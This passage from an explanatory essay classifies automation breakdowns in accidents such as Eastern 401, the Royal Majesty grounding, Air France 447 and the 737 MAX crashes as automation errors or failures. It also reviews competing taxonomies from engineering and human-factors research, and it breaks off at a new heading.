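The nose gear had been down and locked, but both bulbs in its light had burned out. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the final four minutes and to detect the descent in time. The landing-gear light had distracted them, and the captain had not made sure that one pilot was watching the flight's progress. The crew also did not know how little force would change the aircraft's attitude in control wheel steering. Eastern required its pilots to use the command modes,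 so they had little chance to learn this.

The NTSB found no malfunction in the aircraft apart from the two bulbs. If altitude hold disengaged because a pilot pressed on the column, it worked as designed. This was still an automation failure, because altitude hold was off when the crew expected it to be on. The first officer's question about 2,000 feet, five seconds before impact, is good evidence that he thought it was on.

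### Is a stopped machine easy to notice?

The idea that people easily notice when a machine stops fits the blank navigation screen, because the driver was looking at it and wanted information from it. It also fits the unlit nose-gear light, which the crew noticed at once because they needed it to come on before they could land.

A loss of altitude hold is hard to notice at first, because the aircraft simply stays level when the function works and may stay nearly level for some time after it fails. A partial loss can also falsely reassure pilots. On Flight 401, the autopilot's lever was still in place and the aircraft was keeping to its heading, which a pilot could easily take as a sign that the autopilot was flying normally. MITRE's review of experiments suggests that other pilots have this difficulty too, since the failure they took longest to detect was a passive one in pitch control.

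Interviews can capture only the disengagements that drivers noticed, so the Tesla drivers' accounts may underrepresent silent ones. The accounts describe many beeps and red warnings, but a driver with both hands on the wheel might steer through a silent disengagement without knowing that the system had stopped.

A warning helps only if someone notices it. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that the main job of human factors, the study of how people work with machines, is to specify how an interface conveys what automation is doing. The L-1011's interface conveyed the loss of altitude hold by removing indications from view, and a light going out is probably easier to overlook than one coming on. Even the chime, a positive signal, did not alert two men absorbed in another problem.

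### China Airlines Flight 006

According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the autopilot on China Airlines Flight 006 stayed engaged until the captain switched it off himself. McBride and colleagues nevertheless cite the flight, alongside Eastern 401, as a case in which pilots missed a disengagement.

On 19 February 1985 the aircraft was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet with 274 people on board. Its outer right engine failed to regain power after an automatic reduction and flamed out about a minute and a half later. The remaining engines pushed harder on the left than on the right, which tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it held the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left, which moved the control surfaces on the wings.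 As the aircraft slowed, it needed more and more of this correction.

| Pacific time | Control wheel, degrees left | Bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:12:30 | about 7 | about 2° left |
| 10:13:05 | about 20 | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9 (autopilot's limit) | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9 | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22 | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20 | 64° right |

For more than a minute the wheel turned further while the wings barely moved. Once the wheel reached the autopilot's limit, the aircraft began to roll to the right. The captain was watching the airspeed, which was falling. He did not have his hands on the wheel and did not regularly check its position. At about 10:14:30 he switched off the system that was holding the altitude. Twenty seconds later he disconnected the autopilot so that he could lower the nose faster, and the first officer saw him do it.

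The aircraft rolled over and fell some 30,000 feet in less than two and a half minutes. The captain recovered control after the aircraft came out of the clouds at about 11,000 feet, and landed in San Francisco. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured. The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Sheridan and Nadler also treat the flight as a case of over-reliance.

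Flight 006 is therefore a poor example of an unnoticed disengagement. The autopilot was still working, but the crew did not notice that it had reached the limit of its correction. It could no longer keep the wings level, which might be called a partial loss, but it had not stopped responding and nobody had disengaged it. A loud disconnection at 10:13:43 would have been an automation failure, but probably safer than what happened. The captain would still have had to apply the rudder, but he would have taken over an aircraft banked at about 3 degrees instead of 64.

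## Breakdowns that cross the line

Suppose a car's navigation aid loses its satellite signal in a tunnel and starts estimating the car's position from its speed and heading. The loss of satellite positioning is an automation failure. If the aid is still estimating ten miles after the tunnel, the map may look normal but show the car on the wrong road, which is an automation error. One kind of breakdown can cause the other in this way, and can also hide it. Both happened on a cruise ship in 1995.

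### The Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995 the passenger ship Royal Majesty, with 1,509 people on board, ran aground on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to an antenna cable that came loose the day before, soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston.

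The antenna served a GPS receiver, which sent the ship's position to an autopilot. The autopilot steered along a programmed track and corrected for wind and current. About 52 minutes after departure, the receiver lost the satellite signal. It regained the signal briefly, then lost it for good about 20 minutes after the first loss. From then on it used dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its last known position and the readings of its speed log and gyrocompass. These estimates didn't account for wind and current, so the autopilot no longer corrected for either.

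The wind blew from the east-northeast at about 16 knots. The NTSB estimated that the current it raised could carry the ship about 8 miles a day to the west-southwest. The wind also pushed on the ship's tall sides, which added to the drift. The ship drifted 17 miles in the 33 hours before the grounding, an average of about half a knot, which nobody on the bridge was likely to feel.

The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second, displaying the letters SOL and DR (for "solution" and "dead reckoning"), marking the positions it sent out as invalid, and closing a switch that could have set off a separate alarm. But the installer had not connected one. The letters were small, and the officer on watch probably could not hear the chirp because the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console.

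The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the National Marine Electronics Association explains that the autopilot did not check the invalid marker because two manufacturers had made different assumptions. The association's standard for exchanging data between ships' instruments had no system code for a receiver that had switched to dead reckoning. Raytheon, which made the receiver, therefore labelled all its positions as GPS positions and relied on the invalid marker to identify those estimated by dead reckoning. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank positions or keep repeating the same one, so it did not program the autopilot to check the marker. The NTSB held that STN Atlas should have programmed this check, but it also asked the association to provide an explicit way to indicate dead reckoning.

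As another safeguard, the autopilot did its own dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the result differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. This check was useful while the receiver had satellite signals. Once the receiver was using dead reckoning too, both calculations took their speed and heading from the same instruments, so they agreed almost exactly while the ship drifted miles off course. The alarm stayed silent, which was a miss caused by an automation failure.

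Past experience gave the officers more reason to trust the silence. The receiver had lost its signal many times before, for a few minutes at a time, which the officers called "chopping". Those losses were hard to overlook because the map on the radar display would jump about and the 200-metre alarm usually sounded. The NTSB thought the officers had come to rely on the alarm instead of checking the receiver's screen.

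This time the map showed the ship within 200 metres of its track, with no jump, and the central display did not change perceptibly when the positions became estimates. The master had his officers plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart repeated the error.

Most of the evidence that the map was wrong came from outside the ship. At about 19:20 the chief officer passed a buoy that had appeared on radar where and when he expected the one marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, 15 miles from the right one, but glare from the setting sun kept him from checking by eye. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy in the lanes, but told the master he had seen it because the GPS showed the ship on track. He then acknowledged but did not act on lookouts'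 reports of a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water dead ahead.

The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which finds its position from radio stations on land. It gave the correct position after the grounding, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned on the voyage. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the buoy he passed soon afterwards, and the NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the receivers. A shallow-water alarm might have alerted them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was set to 0 metres, for use in harbour, instead of the usual 3.

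The officers had to work out from a missing buoy and a few lights that the map was wrong, although it looked normal. Explaining the error would then have been fairly easy, because the receiver's screen displayed SOL and DR the whole time. The crew noticed the letters immediately after the grounding.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the International Chamber of Shipping describes this as a "silent" failure, although the receiver had chirped in the chart room, because nothing sounded at the console. The NTSB blamed the accident on the equipment and also on the officers' over-reliance on automation, the cruise line's poor training and the second officer's failure to act.

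### Air France Flight 447

On Air France Flight 447, wrong airspeed data made the automation disengage. An airliner calculates its speed from the difference between two air pressures, which grows as the aircraft flies faster. Forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes measure the total pressure of the oncoming air, and other sensors measure the static pressure of the surrounding air. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked its probes. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigators, the speed on the left-hand display fell sharply from about 275 knots to 60.

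A blocked probe corrupts the altitude and wind readings as well as the speed. In an example from the BEA, an A330 is flying at 35,000 feet into a 30-knot headwind when ice makes the measured Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) drop from 0.8 to 0.3. The altitude reading falls by about 300 feet, and the calculated speed through the air falls from 461 knots to 182. The aircraft's ground speed, which comes from other sensors, is still 431 knots, so the computer calculates a tailwind of 249 knots.

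The A330 had three systems for measuring speed, and its computers compared their readings. The computers could ignore one reading that disagreed with the other two, but the autopilot needed at least two usable readings. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic control of engine thrust. The false speeds were automation errors. The computers detected them and stopped the autopilot from acting on them, but the disconnection left the pilots with an automation failure.

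An alarm signalled the disconnection but not its cause. Messages on the cockpit's central display covered the autopilot, the thrust and a change in the flight control law, the rules computers use to turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. None indicated that the computers had rejected the speeds. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the next 46 seconds.

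Two co-pilots were at the controls while the captain rested. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, one of them said, "we've lost the speeds". This was correct, but neither co-pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. The BEA found that crews in earlier incidents had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed either.

The co-pilot who was flying had already pulled the nose up. The BEA offered several possible reasons, including that he saw the altitude reading drop by about 300 feet and tried to climb back. If so, he was partly responding to an automation error that persisted after the autopilot disconnected. The BEA found it harder to explain why he kept the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the ocean at 2:14:28, and all 228 people on board died.

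The false speeds lasted only 29 seconds on the left-hand display and at most 61 seconds on the right. The autopilot stayed off after that because a pilot has to re-engage it.

The flight director, a pair of crossbars on each pilot's display that shows how to steer the aircraft, behaved differently. The crossbars disappeared when the speed readings became unusable and returned automatically when enough of the readings agreed again. Just before the stall, they returned in a mode set to climb at 1,400 feet per minute, and they soon indicated that the nose should be slightly higher. The BEA thought that disappearing and reappearing made the crossbars more credible, since a pilot could assume they appeared only when they were valid. They may have correctly shown how to climb at 1,400 feet per minute, but a pilot who relied on them to fly safely would have been following an automation error.

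The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped shortly after the captain returned, although the aircraft was still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The warning depended on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. To prevent false warnings, the computers treated measurements of this angle as invalid whenever all the measured speeds were below 60 knots. By the time the warning stopped, the stall itself was probably causing the low speed readings, since they became valid again when the nose came down.

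So the warning was unavailable when the pilots needed it, which is an automation failure. But the silence was the same as if the aircraft had recovered. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning returned. At least twice, he seems to have responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

How much this affected him is uncertain, because none of the pilots ever mentioned the warning. The BEA also thought it was doubtless too late to recover the aircraft by the time the captain returned. The pilots had to work out that the speed readings had been false but were now mostly usable, that the aircraft had stalled, and that the stall was not necessarily over when the warning stopped.

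### Turkish Airlines Flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed just short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, killing nine people. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the left radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, showed −8 feet during the approach. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, reduced thrust as if the aircraft were in the final phase of landing.

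*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) attributes the loss of power to the autothrottle's flare mode, which is meant for the moments just before touchdown. The autopilot was still flying the approach, and an aircraft that holds its path with the engines at idle eventually flies too slowly.

Only the altimeter had malfunctioned, and it was still sending a height. The autothrottle then took the wrong action, which is an automation error. But if the function in question is "maintaining speed", it was unavailable when the pilots expected it, which fits the definition of an automation failure. Either way, the pilots had to notice the falling speed and add power themselves.

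The pilots may have missed the loss of speed at first partly because they expected to slow down. According to HeraldNet's *Boeing altimeter blamed in Turkish 737 crash*, they were descending more steeply than usual and needed to lose speed in any case. Low thrust may therefore have been about right for a time, although the autothrottle had selected it because of a false height. The altimeter's reading was wrong throughout, but the low thrust became an automation error only when the aircraft had slowed enough and needed power again.

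The pilots could see an impossible height displayed on one side of the cockpit, and they could see the airspeed falling. According to Lacagnina (2010), they did not heed the airspeed until the stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn of an approaching stall. Their reaction was then uncoordinated, and they applied full power too late. To explain the breakdown as well as correct it, they would have had to connect the wrong height with the lack of engine power, and they had very little time.

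The altimeter was only part of the cause. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport* (2010), as quoted by Lacagnina, describes the accident as the result of "a convergence of circumstances".

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A false reading also led to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. The plane had a system called MCAS that lowered the nose if the aircraft was in or near a stall. It did this through the trim, an adjustment of the tail that raises or lowers the nose without the pilot having to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

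As van Paassen and colleagues explain, the original MCAS acted when the measured angle of attack was above a threshold, the autopilot was off, and the flaps, which pilots extend from the wings for take-off and landing, were fully retracted. MCAS then trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds and repeated this for as long as the conditions held.

In both crashes the measured angle of attack was falsely high from the start of the flight. MCAS did nothing at first because the flaps were extended for take-off. Once the flaps were retracted and the autopilot was off, MCAS worked as programmed but produced the wrong output, correcting a stall that did not exist.

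An automation failure can also help make this automation error possible. One condition for MCAS to act is that the autopilot is off, and the same bad data can make the autopilot disconnect. A pilot who distrusts the instruments may also switch the autopilot off to fly by hand.

Boeing's designers and test pilots expected crews to handle an MCAS breakdown with the checklist for runaway trim, which is trim that moves when it shouldn't. But the instrument faults that triggered MCAS also set off many alarms and made other instruments give wrong readings, so the pilots were already busy diagnosing those problems when the trim began to move.

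The pilots could see and hear these symptoms, but their instruments did not show the angle of attack. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that a person watching the signal would have concluded that the sensor was faulty, because an aircraft that is climbing and accelerating normally is not in a continuous stall. This seems right, but reasoning this way is much easier with one signal than with a cockpit full of alarms. The pilots had to infer the false reading from its effects, then work out that it was also why the nose kept going down. Correcting the trim did not strictly require that explanation, because the checklist would apply no matter what had set the trim moving.

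Boeing later changed when MCAS activates. According to van Paassen and colleagues, it now does so only if the two angle-of-attack sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees, and only once per high reading. If one sensor is wrong by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS does nothing. The sensor still produces an automation error, but this now leads to an automation failure, at least for a pilot counting on MCAS in a real stall.

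### Stating the boundary and the time

Two people could apply the same definitions to any of these accidents and choose different labels. A technician who examined only the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver would find an automation failure, because satellite positions were unavailable. The receiver arguably made no automation error, since it marked its estimates as invalid. For an officer at the console, it was an automation error, because the autopilot and map were working but the map showed the ship in the wrong place.

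They disagree because they draw the boundary of the automation in different places. Van Paassen and colleagues note that, from a technical point of view, sensors are arguably not part of the automation. They add that operators care mainly about what the automation does for them, so when a faulty sensor makes it behave badly, operators see a failure of the automation.

That is a good reason to draw a wide boundary for error management, though a narrower one suits the person who has to repair the cable. The watch officer had to deal with what reached the console, whether the fault lay in the antenna, the receiver or the autopilot.

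Some breakdowns are hard to trace to any single part. On Qantas Flight 72, another case that van Paassen and colleagues discuss, the aircraft's electronics sent some data with the wrong label, so computers misinterpreted the angle of attack. The Royal Majesty's receiver likewise sent reasonable estimates, which became misleading when the autopilot treated them as satellite positions. Apart from the loose cable, each device did roughly what its manufacturer intended. Raytheon's receiver marked its data as invalid, and STN Atlas's autopilot accurately followed the positions it received, but the ship still ran aground.

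A breakdown's label can also change over time, even if the boundary stays fixed. When the Royal Majesty's receiver permanently lost its satellite signals, its first position estimates were almost exactly right. If the ship drifted at a steady rate, it was 200 metres off course after about 13 minutes, which was the autopilot's limit for a discrepancy. The automation failure began at 13:11 on 9 June, but by that standard the automation error began at about 13:25.

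The table applies the definitions to one part or function at a time.

| Accident | Part or function | Time | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Royal Majesty | Satellite positioning | From 13:11 on 9 June | Automation failure |
| Royal Majesty | Position shown at the console | From about 13:25 until the grounding | Automation error |
| Air France 447 | Speed measurement | About a minute from 2:10:05 | Automation error |
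| Air France 447 | Autopilot | From 2:10:05 until the crash | Automation failure |
| Turkish Airlines 1951 | Radio altimeter | While it showed −8 feet | Automation error |
| Turkish Airlines 1951 | Maintaining speed | Once the aircraft needed power | Automation failure |
| 737 MAX | Angle-of-attack reading | From the start of the flight | Automation error |
| 737 MAX | MCAS | Before the flaps were in | No breakdown |
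| 737 MAX | MCAS | While it trimmed the nose down | Automation error |

The distinction is not arbitrary, even though redrawing the boundary can change the label. Once someone has specified "the autopilot of Flight 447 at 2:11", the autopilot was disengaged, and no argument about definitions will turn that into a wrong output. Labels based on different boundaries can both be correct, just as a passenger walking towards the back of a train can be moving backwards relative to the carriage and forwards relative to the track.

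The objection does apply to labels that don't state the boundary. HeraldNet's article attributes Flight 1951's loss of power to the "autopilot", whereas the Dutch Safety Board names the autothrottle. A reader who took the article literally might look for a fault in the autopilot, which was still flying the approach. Similarly, two people could agree on what happened in every accident in a set and still count different numbers of automation errors and automation failures.

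Satellite positioning on the Royal Majesty was unavailable from 13:11 on 9 June. From a few minutes later until the ship grounded the next evening, the console showed an increasingly wrong position. Saying only that "the navigation system failed" is too vague to show what the officers faced.

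## Other ways of classifying breakdowns

An engineer who builds fault-tolerant computers could use "error" and "failure" to describe the Royal Majesty's navigation system precisely, but would mean something different by each word than McBride and colleagues do. Other researchers classify breakdowns by their source, or by whether the automation surprised its operator. These schemes group the same accidents differently, and some make distinctions that a two-way split cannot.

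### Faults, errors and failures in computing

In 1980 two professional bodies set up a joint committee on the terminology of fault-tolerant computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the definitions that grew out of the committee's work. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state, usually inside the system, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

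In engineering terms, a loose electrode on an electrocardiogram is a fault, and the distorted recording it causes inside the machine is an error. If the software then reports atrial fibrillation in a patient with a healthy heart, that report is a failure. McBride and colleagues would call it an automation error, so an engineer and a psychologist could use different words for the same event.

An error does not always lead to a failure. A cross-check may stop it, or the system may never use the corrupted data. The engineers' terms therefore cover the case of the patient with a loose electrode who really does have atrial fibrillation, in which the machine contained an error that did not become a failure.

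A failure in one part of a system can be a fault for the part that depends on it. On the Royal Majesty, the loose antenna cable was a fault that stopped the GPS receiver from delivering satellite positions. This was a failure of the receiver and an external fault for the autopilot. The autopilot then held a false position (an error), and the console showed that position to the officers (a failure).

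Avižienis and colleagues also divide failures by what the user receives. The table gives the nearest equivalents in the scheme of McBride and colleagues.

| Dependability term | Example | Nearest term in McBride and colleagues' scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | A loose electrode | None (a possible cause of a breakdown) |
| Error | A distorted recording inside the machine | None, unless it makes the output wrong |
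| Content failure | A false report of atrial fibrillation | Automation error |
| Timing failure | A collision warning that sounds too late | Automation error (a miss until it sounds) |
| Erratic failure | A speed display that jumps about at random | Automation error |
| Halt failure | A navigation screen frozen on its last image | Automation failure |
| Silent failure | A blank navigation screen | Automation failure |
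| Shutdown | A driver switches off the automatic steering | No breakdown |

"Silent failure" means different things in engineering and in research on operators. For Avižienis and colleagues, it means that the system delivers nothing at all, even if a separate alarm announces the fact. In research on operators, it usually means a failure that goes unannounced, and the machine may still be producing output. Avižienis and colleagues call that an unsignalled failure. They add that the mechanism that checks for failures can also fail, by signalling a loss that has not occurred or by not signalling one that has.

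Engineers also name systems after the way they fail. A fail-halt system is one that, to an acceptable extent, fails only by halting. If it delivers nothing when it halts, it is fail-silent.

Avižienis and colleagues judge a system by its function, meaning what people intend it to do, rather than by its written specification, which may describe that function badly. The hospital software that applied overly broad criteria for kidney injury would therefore have failed in their sense, although it followed the criteria correctly. They accept the awkward consequence that people may disagree about whether a system has failed, and may recognise some failures only by their results.

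Robotics has borrowed the same chain of fault, error and failure. In an example from *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, poor lighting (a fault) causes an error in a robot's face recognition, which leads to a failure. But the review also includes perceived failures, because people sometimes mistake a robot's intended behaviour for an error when they did not expect it. Avižienis and colleagues define failure by whether the service was correct, regardless of whether it surprised anyone.

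### Malfunction or surprise

Researchers who study operators have debated how far an operator's surprise should count as an automation failure. On a narrow definition, automation fails only when the machine malfunctions. Sebok and Wickens suggested a much broader definition in 2017. According to *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024), it could include software glitches, hardware breakdowns and uses that the designers did not intend. Slides on the US National Academies website include a still wider case, in which automation fails to perform as the person expects because the person has the wrong mental model of what it is doing.

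The choice of definition affected whether one experiment counted as evidence. Skraaning and Jamieson, who study operators in a nuclear control-room simulator, gave crews an automated procedure that required several pressure relief valves to open and then close. One valve stuck open, so the automation could not continue to the next step. Critics, including Wickens, objected that the valve had malfunctioned, not the automation, which would make the experiment a poor test of how people cope when automation fails. Endsley criticised the experiment on several other grounds but thought the stuck valve was representative of many real automation failures.

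McBride and colleagues' definitions would support Endsley here. The valve may lie outside the automation, but the automated procedure stopped, and if the crew expected it to continue, they had an automation failure to manage.

Skraaning and Jamieson replied in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), arguing that both definitions make it hard to say what a model of human performance explains. They challenged the narrow definition by reviewing three aviation events in which automation worked as designed but received false data from another part of the aircraft. Excluding such events would leave out some of the accidents that most need explaining.

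One objection to the broad definition is that it could make every unwelcome outcome an automation failure. For example, one driver might wrongly believe that ordinary cruise control steers round bends, while another's automatic steering seizes up. If an experimenter reports that both "experienced an automation failure", readers cannot tell what the experiment tested. The first driver needed better instruction, while the second needed a working steering motor or to take over quickly.

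Skraaning and Jamieson's objection to the broad definition depends partly on their purpose. They wanted a term wide enough to cover what goes wrong in industry but specific enough for experimenters to agree on what they were studying. They also found it hard to recreate social and organisational problems realistically, even in an advanced simulator. An accident investigator doesn't have to recreate those problems, so has less reason to leave them out.

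Van Paassen and colleagues say that automation fails if it prevents operators from achieving the goals they are responsible for, whether or not it malfunctions or surprises them. This definition would include MCAS, although it worked as programmed, and exclude a mode change that is surprising but harmless.

### Skraaning and Jamieson's categories

Skraaning and Jamieson classify what they call mechanisms, which are characteristic patterns in how components, software or people work badly, alone or together. A mechanism is distinct from the root cause of an accident and from the operator's response. On Eastern 401, for instance, the mechanism was the unintended release of altitude hold. Whatever made a pilot press on the control column was the trigger, and the crew's failure to notice the release was a response.

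They group these mechanisms into three categories, with a fourth set apart.

Elementary automation failures are isolated faults in the automation's own parts, such as a loss of power, a programming mistake or broken hardware. These faults cause the automation to lose some of its function.

Systemic automation failures arise from the way parts work together, or from a mismatch between the automation and its circumstances. A sensor may feed false data to a computer that is working properly, or two automatic systems may act against each other. One commentator, Roth, added an example from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident. Similar plants fared differently in the same disaster, partly because of "race" conditions, in which the result depends on which event happens first. Another, Cummings, described an AI vision system that disregarded sensor data because it did not fit the system's expectations.

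Human-automation interaction breakdowns come from designs that fit people poorly. The automation may have hidden modes, give misleading support, or hold authority that the operator should have.

Human and organisational slips and misconceptions include switching automation on or off by accident and using it without enough training. Skraaning and Jamieson place these outside their main category, automation-induced problems, but attribute most of them to poor usability, workload, policy or training rather than to careless operators.

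In their rejoinder to the commentaries, Skraaning and Jamieson applied the categories to accidents that Mumaw had collected. The last column of the table adds the label that would apply under McBride and colleagues' definitions.

| Accident | Mechanism | Skraaning and Jamieson's category | Automation error or failure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Midwest Express 490 | Icing deprived the crew of a reliable airspeed reading | Elementary | Error if the display showed a false speed, failure if it showed none |
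| Air Transat 236 | A working automatic system hid the failure of a component | Systemic | Neither, if the system's own output was right |
| Turkish Airlines 1951 | Automation worked outside the conditions it was designed for, in an unexpected mode | Systemic and interaction breakdown | Either, depending on the boundary |
| Eastern 401 | Accidental deactivation | Slip or misconception | Failure |
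| Kenya Airways 507 | Nobody engaged the autopilot | Slip or misconception | Failure |

Breakdowns in the same category of one classification can fall into different categories of the other. For example, an elementary failure can give the operator a wrong reading or no reading, and an automation failure can start with a broken wire or with a pilot accidentally bumping a control.

The categories have some independent support. Smith and Spencer had separately listed factors that contribute to automation failures, to help experts devise test scenarios for autonomous aircraft. Skraaning and Jamieson found that the two lists overlapped substantially.

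### Does the operator need to know the source?

The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published fifteen commentaries on the taxonomy in a 2024 special issue. Several, including the one by van Paassen and colleagues, cast doubt on whether the taxonomy's categories matter to operators, who care mainly about the function they have lost.

Pritchett argued that when automation fails, a pilot's immediate task is to bring the aircraft back to a stable state, often by switching the automation off and doing its work by hand. Working out whether the software or an actuator is at fault can wait until there is time, or until maintenance staff can investigate safely on the ground.

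Pritchett's argument is persuasive about the sources of breakdowns, but it does not extend to the difference between an automation error and an automation failure. Switching off an autopilot is a good response when it is steering wrongly, but does nothing if it has already stopped. So even a pilot who can wait to find out why the automation broke down has to know whether it is still acting. The argument also assumes that the pilot has already noticed a problem, and the source may affect how long that takes. A system that compensates for a broken component, as on Air Transat 236, can considerably delay the pilot's noticing.

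Endsley objected that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the taxonomy's various mechanisms, and she saw no clear difference in outcomes among the aviation accidents and incidents she examined. Her accident data are weak evidence on this question, because accident lists mostly leave out the breakdowns that crews handled well. If pilots recover from nine in ten elementary failures but only half of systemic ones, the resulting accidents could still look much alike. Her main point still holds, though, and Skraaning and Jamieson conceded it. They were running simulator experiments to find out whether systemic failures cause operators particular trouble.

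Mumaw thought the discussion should have focused on the interface. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* treats the interface as the problem both when automation fails and when it works as designed but an unsafe event still follows. In both cases, the crew have an incomplete or mistaken picture of what the automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that this focus needlessly limits the profession, and that researchers should understand recurring mechanisms before trying to prevent their effects.

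Mumaw's argument is stronger where the mechanism is already familiar. Pilots can lose altitude hold safely if the display makes the loss obvious, so a list of mechanisms alone is not enough to judge how dangerous that loss is. But a designer has to know what a display should reveal. To think of showing the 737 MAX's pilots that MCAS was acting on a false angle of attack, a designer would first have had to imagine that it could.

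Dekker and Woods described the MCAS accidents as cases of "wrong, strong and silent" automation. Such automation is wrong because its actions suit the world as its program represents it, not the world as it is. It is strong because it can act without the operator's agreement, and silent because its interface gives poor feedback on what it is doing or about to do. They also emphasised that operators may find it hard to redirect. Like van Paassen and colleagues, they rejected defining the automation so narrowly around the software that its makers can say it did not fail. Skraaning and Jamieson agreed on this point but complained that this style of writing is vivid but does not produce ideas that can be tested in experiments.

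That criticism seems unfair to these terms, because an experimenter could separately vary whether the automation's output is wrong, how much it can do without permission and how clearly it displays its actions. "Wrong" is close to what is meant by an automation error, and the other terms describe properties that make the same error easier or harder to survive.

### Overlapping categories and blame

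Loft welcomed the taxonomy but could not always tell its categories apart. For example, bad advice caused by faulty programming could be an elementary failure or an interaction breakdown caused by misleading support. Loft also asked how a systemic failure caused by hidden flaws in the automation's logic differs from an interaction breakdown caused by hidden modes.

Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had grouped mechanisms by shared characteristics, as biologists group animals, rather than by their effects on operators. An elementary failure involves a loss of function, whereas an interaction breakdown reflects a weakness in the design of the interaction. They added that designers typically include hidden modes on purpose, even if doing so is unwise, but don't intend flaws in the logic.

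This answers Loft's questions for someone with access to the design documents. It would not help an operator, because a deliberate hidden mode and an accidental flaw may surprise the operator in exactly the same way. It also does not settle every case for an analyst, because a designer may have intended each of two rules without foreseeing what they would do together.

Van Paassen and colleagues proposed four classes based on Jens Rasmussen's account of human behaviour, which distinguishes practised skills, rule-following and reasoning from knowledge. Basic failures involve broken or badly installed hardware, and are likened to a practised movement going wrong. In design-induced failures, the automation follows its rules in circumstances its designers did not foresee. When a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX, for example, a device that automatically opened the cockpit door after a loss of cabin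 pressure apparently caused the door to slam into a lavatory door and block it. Coordination failures occur when automation is hard to observe, understand or control, as when a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and the driver has no quick way to override it. Systemic failures occur when several functions interact, sometimes because they all depend on one sensor.

The comparison with human skills and rules fits the basic and design-induced classes well. Skraaning and Jamieson noted that it fits the other two less clearly, and that what van Paassen and colleagues call "systemic" covers parts of two categories in their own taxonomy. "Systemic failure" may therefore not mean the same thing in two articles from the same journal issue.

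Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, suggested using the categories as overlapping labels. An operator who does not understand the automation may have had too little training, but a better interface might have reduced the training needed. Applying both labels would lead the people responsible for training and for design to discuss the case together. The proposal is sensible, and Skraaning and Jamieson had in effect adopted it when they put Turkish Airlines 1951 under two headings.

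Chiou also worried about blame. After an accident, the phrase "automation failure" directs attention to the technology and "human performance challenges" directs it to the operator, while an organisation that knew about a problem and did nothing may go unnoticed. Endsley thought the slips category blamed operators outright. Skraaning and Jamieson denied this, pointing to the entries on training, workload and policy, but they reworded parts of the taxonomy to guard against that reading. The terms "automation error" and "automation failure" carry a similar risk. The autopilot on Flight 507 had no fault, but a careless reader could take "automation failure" to mean that it did.

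Much of the disagreement came from people having different goals. Endsley wanted a model of the barriers that stop a breakdown from becoming an accident, other commentators wanted help with design, and Skraaning and Jamieson wanted better experiments. In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson described the taxonomy as scaffolding that they might be ready to discard. They also observed that none of the fifteen commentaries defended the kinds of breakdown that experimenters usually present to participants.

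### What driving studies have tested

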